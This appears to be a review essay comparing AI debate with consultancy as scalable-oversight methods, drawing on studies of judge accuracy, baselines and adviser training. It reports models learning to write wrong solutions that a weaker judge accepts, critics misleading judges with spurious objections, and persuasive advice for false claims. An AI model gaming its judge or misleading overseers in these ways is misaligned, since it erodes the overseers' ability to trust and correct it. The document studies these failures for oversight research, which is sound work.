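In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters and consultants could read. Software marked which of their quotations were genuine. The researchers limited every transcript to 900 words so that debate did not give judges more text than consultancy.

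| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over judging alone, for both human judges and the AI judge. A single adviser raised human judges' accuracy by 18 points, even though the adviser was wrong half the time, but raised the AI judge's by only 6. The AI judge was more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were.

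*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks with AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Most judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When nothing was hidden, as in maths and logic problems, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate. The researchers say that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because of the 50/50 assignment.

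The researchers also tried open consultancy, in which the adviser picked the right answer to 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. They compared this with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have picked and the other opposes it. Open consultancy gave more accurate judgments on the hidden-text questions, but judges noticed the model's wrong answers much more often in a debate. Open consultancy did well largely because the adviser was usually right, which doesn't help judges catch its mistakes.

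### How much comes from rebuttal

Debate lets judges hear both sides and lets each side answer the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated these effects using questions about the same kind of stories. They included an "ensembled" condition, in which the judge scores the case for each answer separately and the researchers average the results.

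| Condition | Accuracy | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | Evidence for both answers |
| Double consultancy | 75% | Direct comparison |
| Debate | 77% | Sight of the opponent's arguments |

Debate leads single consultancy by 9 points, and 7 of those points remain when neither side can reply to the other. The other 2 points, or about nine of the 433 questions, may not come from rebuttal either. The debaters had trained to win debates, while the same model, trained for single consultancy, wrote the arguments in all three consultancy conditions. Judges were also just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply. The debaters were small models (8 billion parameters), so stronger ones might make better use of a chance to reply.

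Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, to be more even-handed so that consultancy would be a harder baseline to beat. The judge had at first agreed with the adviser 72% of the time. They note that the judge used by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest advisers over 90% of the time. When half the advice is wrong, a judge that agrees that often can't score above 60%, so part of debate's lead in that study comes from the judge's tendency to agree with advisers.

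An opponent may still matter during training. Judges became 4 points more accurate as the debaters trained, but not as the advisers trained. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as much from the stories as at the start, while the advisers mostly repeated their earlier quotations.

### Training the adviser

Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that debate should have to beat an adviser trained to be as convincing as possible. In training, the adviser picks an answer and justifies it, and its reward is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. After training, the developer uses whatever answer the adviser picks. If true answers are easier to defend, even a deceptive model has to pick them to earn the highest reward. Without this training, open consultancy relies on the model already being honest.

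In theory, a trained adviser could beat debate. Suppose judges rate arguments for true answers 51 out of 100 on average and arguments for false ones 49, but individual ratings vary unpredictably with a standard deviation of 20. A judge who compares one argument from each side will pick the true answer 53% of the time. An adviser who knows the averages will pick the true answer every time. Roger estimated a 70% chance that trained open consultancy would beat debate on the story questions.

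Khan, who led the earlier study, doubts that truth has this advantage when the judge hears only one side. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, and at another time accept one that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge would have to compare the two arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) supports part of this objection. It found that language models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure of the answer. False claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth, and those people need an adviser less.

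Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test of Roger's proposal in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the control condition, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. This amounts to trained open consultancy, although the paper does not use that term. In the debate condition, the same model also trained as a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided.

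The control's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Debate peaked at 74.7% and largely stayed there. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the control's peak and that result. Debate's stability matters more than the 2-point difference between the peaks, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training. But the researchers used a quarter of the control's learning rate for debate and spent half of each batch training the critic. Slower training may explain part of why debate's accuracy held up longer, though probably not why its peak was higher.

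Debate also needed a word limit on critiques, because in early trials without one the critic won almost every time by writing at length. The researchers cite similar work by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, reject both assigned and open consultancy as baselines for judge accuracy. Beating assigned consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Accuracy under open consultancy depends on how honest today's models are. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI chooses to say. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to simple maths problems over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust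 would score over 90% without any oversight.

They propose measuring how much more a model would earn by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the AI argues for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge fully believes whichever answer the AI argues for.

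The experiment used a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities. The table gives that difference for 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Method | *p*(true) − *p*(false) |
|---|---|
| Debate | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 61 points |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 14 to 18 points |

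Debate beats consultancy by at least 50 points but beats the judge alone by only 7 to 9. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that consultancy does so poorly because questioning the adviser makes the judge easier to manipulate. The prompts may also be a reason, since only the consultancy advisers were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct.

The squared-error version is closer to assigned consultancy than the criticism suggests. It ranks methods in the same order as the average probability the judge gives to the right answer when the AI argues for each side half the time. The measure therefore keeps the 50/50 split, but to compare two incentives rather than to forecast how often advisers will be wrong. It also assumes that a model told to defend a false answer behaves like one that deceives without being told to.

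### Controls in recent studies

Assigned consultancy is still common, but some studies now also record what judges believed beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the accuracy of people judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's gain is therefore about 10 points relative to consultancy and about 7 points relative to the judges' own earlier answers.

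*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used the same two controls with less familiar scientific topics. Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, there were probably about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size, a gap as large as the 9 points between their final scores would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

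*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy as its main control. In this condition, a stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution to a weaker judge, who could see the whole problem. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they recognise right and wrong solutions. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two, in which the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

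The size of the gain also depended on how well the control worked. With one pair, a simpler prompt for the judge raised the consultancy score and left the debate score almost unchanged, which cut debate's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. On programming problems, adding a second independent adviser did not close the gap, so extra computation did not explain the gain. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing. Because that first statement already responds to the solution, the result supports having one round of criticism. Elasky and colleagues did not train their advisers to convince the judge, so they did not test debate against Roger's strongest version of the control.

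### The case for assigned consultancy

Julian Michael, who helped introduce consultancy in 2023, defended the 50/50 assignment in a reply to Roger. If an adviser that chooses its own answer is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% just by deferring to it, which leaves little room to see differences between oversight methods. Starting from 50% makes it easier to measure how much useful information each method gives the judge. Michael would not use assigned consultancy to answer real questions, and he thinks the fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the model also chooses its answer. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a baseline for researchers trying to make debate work, but not for those asking how best to use an untrusted expert.

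Recchia and colleagues point out that assigned consultancy also tests judges equally on right and wrong advice, though their own experiments let the AI choose its answer. In a study with 200 questions, an adviser who is right 90% of the time gives wrong advice on only 20, while an assigned adviser gives it on 100. If judges reject 40% of the wrong advice, the standard error of that rate is 11 percentage points with 20 cases and 5 with 100.

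Assigned mistakes may be easier to catch than real ones, which weakens this defence. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, judges rejected wrong advice less often when the adviser had picked the answer itself. The researchers suggest that the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average, whereas random assignment also produces wrong advice on easy questions. Open consultancy, in which the adviser picks its own answer, is also closer to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy, and that model has normally picked its own answer.

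Researchers can get most of the benefits of both designs from one set of sessions. They can assign answers at random and record which answer the model would have picked, as Kenton and colleagues did. If they break down accuracy by both whether the model would have picked the assigned answer and whether that answer was right, readers can calculate the result for an adviser of any reliability. Testing an adviser trained to convince the judge would still require a separate experiment.
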